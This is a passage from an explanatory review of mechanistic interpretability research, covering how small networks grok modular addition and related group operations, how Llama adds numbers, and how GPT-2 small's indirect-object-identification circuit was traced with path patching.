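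Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network replaces memorisation, which already gets every training example right, with the Fourier algorithm because the algorithm achieves the same training loss with smaller weights. The weights needed for memorisation grow with each additional example, while those needed for the algorithm stay the same size. Weight decay therefore favours the algorithm once there are enough examples, even though memorisation is quicker to learn.

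Several of their experiments fit this explanation. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint on training that discourages complicated solutions), the network never generalised. In the run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the algorithm did not form. When trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network kept memorising for all 40,000 epochs. Grokking appeared at 30% to 50%, and at 60% or more the network generalised without a delay. The modulus also mattered, because it changes the number of pairs. At 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, and the network generalised immediately.

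Power and colleagues' network grokked in a million-update run without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspected that instabilities in the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, can have a similar effect to weight decay, but they did not test this. Their experiments therefore show only that regularisation was necessary for grokking in their own set-up.

### What the paper left unexplained

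Nanda and colleagues showed which waves go into the MLP layer's neurons and which products come out, but they fitted formulas to the outputs instead of explaining how 512 ReLU functions produce them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out this gap in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) and explained how the layer works in networks that use a related method, the "pizza" algorithm. In their account, each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve.

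The paper also did not explain why training finds waves. Waves can solve the problem, but that doesn't guarantee that small adjustments to random weights will lead to them. He et al. offer an explanation for two-layer networks. A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of every frequency, and training strengthens all of them at once. A frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are better aligned. Growth speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so a frequency with a small early lead outgrows the others, and the neuron ends up with a single frequency.

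He and colleagues proved this for networks that start with very small weights and square their inputs, and observed the same single-frequency pattern in networks with ReLU. The result explains what each neuron learns, but not how many frequencies the whole network keeps. The 512 neurons in their network covered all 11 frequencies available for modulus 23, whereas the transformer's 512 neurons used five out of 56.

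Their proof also describes the weights as waves from the beginning. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data instead. If the first number is 5, the answer is the second number moved five places around the dial, and every other first number gives a similar shift. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all these shifts. When the weights are small, the shifts largely determine how training changes them, so each frequency grows almost independently of the rest. Weight decay then removes neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. This better explains why waves appear, but it applies only to the early training of a two-layer network without attention.

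The suddenness of grokking is still harder to explain, because if the algorithm develops gradually, test loss might be expected to fall gradually too. Nanda said on AXRP that the paper had not rigorously answered this. One guess was that as the network loses some of its memorised answers, the rest become less useful, so weight decay removes them faster. He also thought that the optimiser might matter, or that the parts of the algorithm might strengthen one another as they form.

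He and colleagues later studied the whole process in a network trained on 75% of the pairs for modulus 23. This network also memorised first, then generalised in two stages. In the first stage, test loss dropped sharply while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. In the second, weight decay slowly raised test accuracy to 100%. However, the total size of the weights was still growing when test loss began to fall steeply, whereas in the transformer it had already been shrinking for thousands of epochs. So the order of events that Nanda and colleagues described may depend on the network and the training settings.

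Restricted and excluded loss also don't predict when the jump will come. They show progress, but nobody had identified a level at which test loss starts to drop. To calculate them, researchers also need the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Researchers could avoid this by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, but they would still need to know that the network uses waves. To track a new ability that a large language model might suddenly gain, they would first need to understand that ability in another model, perhaps a smaller one.

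## What did repeating and extending the modular addition work teach?

Nanda and colleagues had explained how one family of small transformers does modular addition. Later researchers changed the architecture, the operation and the training procedure to see which parts of the explanation still held. Others looked for the same sine and cosine waves in large language models, which learn arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text.

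### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the transformer can make it learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every position got equal weight. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

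The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. This method adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The network with fixed attention used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle and computes the answer from the midpoint's position.

A 12-hour clock face shows why this works. Several pairs of hours add up to 1 o'clock, including 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint of the two inputs. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

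The angle of each line is half the angle of the answer, so the network must double it. If the midpoint lies at angle t, then |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The Pizza therefore doesn't need to multiply a by b, which the Clock does partly through attention.

The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. The formula for the score of a candidate answer c shows the same problem:

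|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, so the right answer scores barely higher than the others. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs that were nearly opposite, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock network.

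This weakness also helps tell the two algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues recorded the logit of the right answer for every pair of inputs, then divided its typical variation among pairs with the same difference a − b by its variation among all pairs. They call the result distance irrelevance. It is low in a Pizza network, usually below 0.4, because the difference largely determines the logit. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, checks whether small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect the output in the same way. They do in a Pizza network, which scored 99%, but generally not in a Clock network, which scored 33%.

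Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and ordinary to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, which still assigns only one number to each position.

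Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not explain. These figures don't measure how often an ordinary transformer departs from the Clock, because the researchers deliberately included networks with weakened attention and used a strict test for circularity.

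Removing attention does not always produce the Pizza either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) trained networks without any attention to add modulo 31, and its checks pointed to the familiar Fourier method. The input weights probably explain the difference. Fixed attention passes on only the average of two embeddings from the same table, and every wave computed from that average contains the factor that vanishes for opposite numbers. Sager and colleagues' networks had separate input weights for a and b, so different neurons could shift the two waves by different amounts and fail on different pairs.

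The Fourier method also appears in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and updates a single internal state. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one to add modulo 113 and found six key frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output layer left accuracy above 99%. Removing four cut it to 28%, and removing all six reduced it to chance. The network had more frequencies than it needed to rank the right answer first, although each additional one can still widen the gap between that answer's score and the others.

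### Are these variants of one scheme?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

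A prime such as 113 can't be split like this, but a wave can group numbers in a similar way. If each step turns a dial by 14 marks, a neuron with frequency 14 is active for numbers that land close together on the dial. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. One active neuron narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further. If researchers renumber each dial so that its frequency becomes 1, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention look much the same.

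The theory also predicts that, if the frequencies are random, the number a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, the theorem guarantees that four random frequencies are enough, at least half the time, for the right answer to outscore every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Six are enough for a modulus ten times as large. Nanda and colleagues' five main networks used between three and five. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. The one exception, which their theory allows for, is that networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding table learn every available frequency.

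This is good evidence that the networks share a general strategy. However, the shared description leaves out details that matter for some purposes. For example, we couldn't predict from it that a Pizza network with one circle will fail on opposite numbers while a Clock network won't. Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how detailed the description is, so Zhong and colleagues were right that the algorithms differ even though McCracken and colleagues were also right that they have something in common.

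The proofs also assume that each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found that a ReLU network with one hidden layer had input weights close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. A square wave still separates one half of the dial from the other, so the idea of approximate cosets still applies, but the theorem does not strictly cover this network.

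### From addition to other operations

Addition modulo 113 is what mathematicians call a group, a set of elements that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form another. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method that would work for any finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. In modular addition, these are 2 × 2 rotation matrices whose entries are the cosines and sines from the Fourier method, with a separate representation for each frequency. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with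 the matrix for each candidate answer c. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For rotations, this gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the original account.

The researchers tested this on a network with one hidden layer that had learned to combine reorderings of five cards. Two representations explained 85% of the variation in its logits. One records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Keeping only the part of the logits that these two explained reduced the loss by 70%. Other networks learned different representations depending on their random starting weights. The researchers concluded that networks share a general method but not the exact circuits, so studying one network isn't enough to predict the details of another.

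In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture and task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that use cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the card in position 1 to position 5. They found no evidence that the network stored or multiplied matrices, except for the simple even-or-odd representation.

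Suppose such a neuron checks whether two reorderings in a row move a card from position 1 to position 5. It adds one number for the position where the first reordering puts that card and another for the position from which the second moves a card to 5. The numbers cancel when the two positions match, so a sum of zero means the card ends up in position 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, are enough to identify any reordering of five cards.

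Stander and colleagues tested predictions of this account. ReLU discards negative sums, so the network needs extra neurons to separate zero from negative values. An absolute value would make this separation easier, and when they substituted it for ReLU in the trained networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. Swapping the weights for the first and second reordering cut accuracy to about 1%. They also showed that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the traces, so much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both explanations.

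Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the network's main representation, the five cards correspond to five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Multiplying by a matrix moves these points onto one another, which accounts for the representations. Reorderings that send a given card to the same place also send its point to the same place, which accounts for the cosets. A full circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

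This explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also tested each explanation more strictly by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the explanation misses something important, the guarantee becomes useless. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For most of the rest it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks did not fit the explanation.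 The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of turning it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

They also ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the account, though failing them could have shown it was wrong. This may be the most useful result of the dispute for someone learning interpretability. Three teams studied a tiny network on a task with known mathematics, and the first two published different algorithms, each supported by ablations or interventions.

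He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron to use a single representation, together with its mirror image where the two differ. Their proof covers two-layer networks that square their inputs and see the complete table of answers during training, so it explains why representations appear but not why a network trained on part of the table gets the rest right.

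### How the wrong transform hid multiplication

Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be an exception. Two papers from 2024, one by Doshi and colleagues and one by Furuta and colleagues, reported that networks trained on it used all the available frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the apparent messiness came from the method of analysis.

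Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings, to multiply modulo 113. The inputs ran from 1 to 112, leaving out zero. The network memorised its training pairs within about 500 epochs and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

Each of these numbers is a power of 3 modulo 113. The powers start 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and then wrap around to 17, because 243 is 17 more than twice 113. The next two are 51 and 40. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm, which is 6 for 51 and 7 for 40. To multiply 51 by 40, we can add the exponents to get 13, and the thirteenth power of 3 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 51 × 40 = 2,040, which is 6 more than 18 × 113. In general, multiplying numbers modulo 113 is the same as adding their discrete logarithms modulo 112.

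A network could therefore multiply by using the Clock on discrete logarithms. Its embedding would contain waves that vary smoothly along the sequence 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, the same values look like noise because neighbouring numbers come from distant parts of the wave. For example, the discrete logarithm of 2 is 12, while that of 3 is 1. An ordinary Fourier transform therefore needs many frequencies to describe the values.

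The solution was to put the numbers in order of their discrete logarithms before applying the transform. Nguyen analysed one trained network both ways:

| Measurement | Usual order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's frequencies (Gini coefficient, 0 = evenly spread) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that clearly stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

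The weights are identical in both columns. The earlier researchers had correctly reported that the ordinary transform shows every frequency, but this did not mean the algorithm was complicated. The four frequencies that stand out are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 alternates between two values, so it records whether a number is an even or odd power of 3.

Nguyen found similarly sparse patterns for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For modulus 113, about 80% of random starting points gave this result. The patterns show how the network represents numbers, but Nguyen reports no ablation of the key frequencies, so the claim that the network then follows each step of the Clock rests partly on the similarity to addition.

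Finding the clean pattern required knowing the mathematics of the task in advance. The ordinary Fourier transform suits addition, so Nanda and colleagues could apply it and see a few clear frequencies. With a less familiar task, a researcher who sees no pattern can't easily tell whether the network has no simple algorithm or the analysis is using the wrong coordinates.

### Why does grokking happen?

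Varma, Shah and colleagues developed Nanda and colleagues' weight-decay explanation of grokking into a theory with testable predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. In their account, a network groks when a task has both a memorising solution and a general one, and the general one is slower to learn but more efficient.

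Only memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. This leads to two surprising predictions:

- **Ungrokking:** if a network has already generalised and training continues on a dataset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorising and lose its test accuracy.
- **Semi-grokking:** near the critical size, neither solution has a clear advantage, so a network may generalise late and only partly.

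Varma and colleagues observed both. Ungrokking is particularly good evidence for the theory, because if the network simply discovered the right answer after enough training, there would be no reason for it to lose that answer later. The theory also fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs never generalised. It is better at explaining which solution the network ends up with than how the network gets there. Other researchers have proposed explanations based on the size of the starting weights, or on a late change from nearly fixed initial features to features learned for the task.

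To study how the general solution develops, Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97, and gave some of them wrong answers for up to 30% of the training examples. The networks given 30% wrong answers never generalised, and their average accuracy on new pairs was 0.4%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then measured the main frequency and phase (the starting point of the wave) in each neuron's weights and replaced the weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phase. Accuracy rose to 95.8%. To check that the replacement wasn't creating the algorithm by itself, Swaroop also applied it to random weights.

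The procedure also recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had only just finished memorising. This supports Nanda and colleagues' view that the algorithm forms well before test accuracy jumps, and suggests that in some networks it begins to form during memorisation. However, Swaroop assumed that every neuron should follow a clean wave of one frequency, which helped the procedure a great deal. The result therefore shows that the weights contained the right frequencies and phases, but it doesn't show that the network could already use them.

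Sager and colleagues studied how the training procedure affects the finished circuit. In standard training, some neurons receive much stronger signals than others about how to change their weights. When the researchers made the signals equally strong, the network still learned the Fourier method, but spread it across nearly the whole layer. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254 out of 256, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

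After training, the spread-out circuit was also less affected when the researchers deleted random neurons. The concentrated one could lose more neurons through deliberate pruning, and it learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that addition had left idle. So when researchers report that a task needs a certain number of neurons, the number may partly reflect how they trained the network.

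### Do language models add this way?

The wave analysis also applied to language models, at least for arithmetic, despite Nanda's doubts. By 2025 several groups, including Kantamneni and Tegmark in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had found that large language models represent numbers with waves. Most of these waves fit the decimal system, repeating at intervals such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which uses "modular" to mean "made of separate parts", argues that language models solve sums digit by digit. The two ideas are partly compatible, since a wave that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit.

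The most detailed comparison with the small networks comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not move six places around a 12-month circle, as a method like the Clock would, even though language models arrange the months in a circle internally.

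To find where the addition happens, the researchers used a form of activation patching that learns which directions in the residual stream to replace. When they replaced the starting month or the number of months to add at the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP, the answer changed as predicted over 95% of the time. After that MLP, they could no longer replace the inputs cleanly, but they could replace the result. The circle of months did not appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the sum.

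They then patched between different kinds of question. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because months questions never require it to represent hundreds. The answer matched the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Even for months questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching revealed that it had the correct sum in 63% of cases.

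Researchers trained probes only on ordinary addition and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these waves also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing every other neuron in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each responsible for one period. For 6 + 8, the period-2 group indicates that the answer is even, the period-10 group indicates that its last digit is 4, and the longer periods help distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. When the researchers removed just the two period-2 neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring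 numbers such as 13 and 15.

Llama and the small network both represent numbers as positions on several circles, find the sum's position on each, and combine the circles to single out an answer. The small network uses the bend in ReLU to produce products, while Llama's MLP neurons multiply two values directly. For the months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input through each of the two values.

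The circles also differ in that the small network's frequencies vary with its random starting weights, while Llama's periods match the way people write numbers. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) likewise describes digit directions related by rotations in Llama-3-8B, an earlier model that answers three-digit sums with about 99% accuracy.

The small network was therefore a useful guide to how a language model might represent and add numbers, but a poor guide to how it would handle a cycle. Llama answers most questions about weekdays, months and hours correctly, but fails at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and only questions that count forward. They also did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February, which requires subtracting 12.

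## How does GPT-2 small choose the right name?

GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text, so the parts that choose a name sit among parts that do other work. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the attention heads that directly affect the two names' logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the start of the sentence. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. They had counted 28 in an earlier abstract, which is still on the ICLR conference website, so some accounts give that number.

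### The sentences and the score

One of the 15 templates reads "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". A program fills the gaps from a list of 100 first names and a list of 20 places and objects. Every entry is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up token for token. Each template also has a version with the first two names in the opposite order, because otherwise a model could get every sentence right by repeating the second name.

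GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these sentences is 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one in a typical sentence. The right name's average probability is 49%, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names. Learners who run the TransformerLens notebook get almost the same average, 3.55, from only eight sentences. Scores on those eight range from 1.72 to 5.77, so the model does much better on some sentences than on others.

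The choice of object can greatly affect how often the model fails. In the tests for *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 sentences about giving someone "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with other objects. The model may often have continued with "the" instead of a name, as in "the keys to the car", which the tests would have counted as a failure.

To find the heads responsible, a learner also needs a contrast sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that different changes to the names isolate different information:

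| Names in the contrast sentence | What differs from "John and Mary … John" |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | the right answer and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | the right answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | whether a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | every name, and whether one repeats |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for checking a finished circuit. The notebook uses the narrow change in the top row. Wang and colleagues mostly used the broad one in the bottom row, and kept the template the same so that the grammar did not change. Their early ablations used averages over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, so removing the heads that detect repetition seemed to have little effect.

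### Following John and Mary through the model

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and choosing the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does roughly the same. Researchers label its heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the classes are:

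| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Where they mainly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
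| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink. Taking one head from each class, the sentence passes through the model like this:

1. At the second "John", head 3.0 attends to the first "John" because the tokens match. Its output indicates where the earlier copy is.
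2. At "and", head 4.11 attends to the token just before it and adds the information that this token was "John".
3. At the second "John" again, the query of head 5.5 matches the information that 4.11 added at "and". Head 5.5 therefore attends to "and", and its output is another sign that the name is a repeat.
4. At "to", head 8.6 attends to the second "John" and copies the information about the repeat.
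5. This information changes the query of head 9.9, also at "to", so that 9.9 attends less to "John" and more to "Mary". Head 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to, which raises the logit for "Mary".
6. Head 10.7 also attends to "Mary" but lowers its logit. The name movers' effect is larger, so "Mary" still wins. Backup heads such as 10.10 contribute little while the name movers are working.

These heads affect one another through all three of a head's inputs, so a learner who follows the circuit sees an example of each. Head 4.11 affects the keys that 5.5 compares with its query, which Nanda's glossary calls key composition. Heads 3.0 and 5.5 affect the values that 8.6 copies (value composition), and 8.6 affects the query of 9.9 (query composition).

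The induction heads are a surprising part of the circuit. They would normally predict "and" here, the token that followed "John" the first time. The circuit needs only the information that "John" has occurred before, which the duplicate-token heads already supply. The TransformerLens notebook guesses that GPT-2 small already had induction heads for continuing repeated text, and that training put them to a second use.

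### Finding the heads

The notebook reaches a rough version of this account with simple methods. It first converts the residual stream at "to" into logits after each layer, skipping the later layers. The model shows no useful preference between the names until layer 7. The attention heads in layer 9 produce almost all of the final preference, and layers 10 and 11 reduce it. Splitting the layers into heads shows that 9.6 and 9.9 add the most to the preference for the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 reduce it.

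This calculation misses heads that affect the answer only through other heads, so the learner next uses activation patching. The learner runs the model on the sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", then restores parts of the original residual stream. Up to layer 7, restoring it at the changed name brings back the answer "Mary". Layers 7 and 8 move the information to the final "to", and after that, restoring the residual stream there brings back the answer.

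Patching individual heads identifies heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 in the early layers and 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle layers. The learner can then restore only a head's values, which determine what information it moves, or only its attention pattern, which determines where it moves that information from. The values matter for the middle heads, which attend to the second name in both sentences, because the information at that position differs. The attention pattern matters for the early heads and the name movers. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to in the same way, so the choice of name depends on where it attends.

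### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components its effect passes through. When a learner replaces the output of 7.9, every later layer responds. The answer may change because 7.9 affects 9.9 directly, because it affects 8.6 and 8.6 affects 9.9, or because it adds something to the logits itself. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for this project, isolates one of these routes. To test whether 7.9 directly affects the query of 9.9, the learner would:

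1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a contrast sentence with three unrelated names, saving all the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again, holding every attention head's output at its original value except that of 7.9, which comes from the contrast sentence. The MLP layers and normalisation steps run as usual.
3. During this run, calculate the query that 9.9 would have had with this altered input, and save it.
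4. Run the original sentence one last time with nothing held fixed. Replace the query of 9.9 with the saved one, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The second run holds head 8.6 fixed, so the change in head 7.9 can't reach head 9.9 through head 8.6. If the logit difference falls in the last run, the direct connection from 7.9 to 9.9 matters. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

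Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct route from A to the output.

Wang and colleagues first tested direct routes to the logits and found the name movers and negative name movers. They then tested routes to the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Testing routes to the S-inhibition heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads, and testing routes to the induction heads' keys revealed the previous-token heads. They also found three weaker heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, when they tested the S-inhibition heads' keys.

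Path patching shows that a connection matters, but not what each head does. The name movers give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would output if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

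They also tested the earlier heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier copy, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy. These roles therefore don't depend on the name templates, although the evidence for the three weaker heads is less clear.

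In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists the paths that should matter, feeds a different input through all the others and checks whether the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to induction heads in a two-layer model. The simplest account, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys and the tokens themselves supply the rest, explained only 28% of the heads' effect. This rose to 49% when they let the relevant tokens also reach the induction heads through other first-layer heads. Calling head 5.5 an induction head is therefore a useful description of its behaviour but leaves much of the mechanism unexplained.

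### How the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name itself, which would reduce attention to "John" wherever it appears, or the position of the first "John", which would reduce attention to that position whatever name is there.

Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from specially altered sentences. Putting "Mary" before "John" in the opening clause changes the position but not the repeated name. Replacing both names with random ones changes the name but not the position. With the rest of the model still working on the original sentence, the logit differences were:

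| Name information | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

Here p is 1 if the position is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the three kinds of name information. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer "John", because the name movers then attend less to the place where "Mary" is.

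The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues altered only the positions in those heads' outputs, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it did when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Altering only the names had less than 8% of that effect. The signal probably represents the distance between the two copies of "John", since adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after). So this part of the circuit mostly passes along the name's position, which a learner who looked only for copies of "John" would miss.

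### Heads that oppose the answer or replace others

In the notebook's sentences, one negative name mover, head 10.7, shifts the odds about sevenfold towards the wrong name on its own. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers limit the model's confidence, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes, but they did not test this.

*Interpretability in the Wild* found the backup name movers by accident, when removing all three name movers barely hurt the model. The notebook shows the same self-repair when only one head is removed. Head 9.9 directly contributes 2.99 to the logit difference of 3.55, so removing it should leave about 0.57, but the difference only falls to 2.92. About 0.8 of the recovery comes from 10.10, a backup head that becomes more active, and another 1.0 comes from 10.7, which opposes the right name less than before. The final normalisation step also rescales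 the outputs, but only by about 4%, which is too little to explain the recovery.

Path patching to the logits avoids this problem because it holds the other heads fixed. It measures the name movers' full direct effect, whereas ordinary ablation makes them look much less important.

"Backup name mover" is a looser category than the others. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads that had an effect above 2% after the removal and didn't belong to another class. They acknowledge that the 2% threshold was arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names about equally, and 11.2 favours the wrong one. The researchers suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, which switched off random parts of GPT-2 during training, so the model did better when other parts could replace them.

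### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues wrote separate tests for whether the circuit does the task, whether it includes everything the model uses, and whether every head in it is necessary. In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference. M∖K is the model without the heads in a set K, and C∖K is the circuit without them.

**Faithfulness** is the difference between the model and the circuit:

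|F(M) − F(C)| = 3.56 − 3.10 = 0.46

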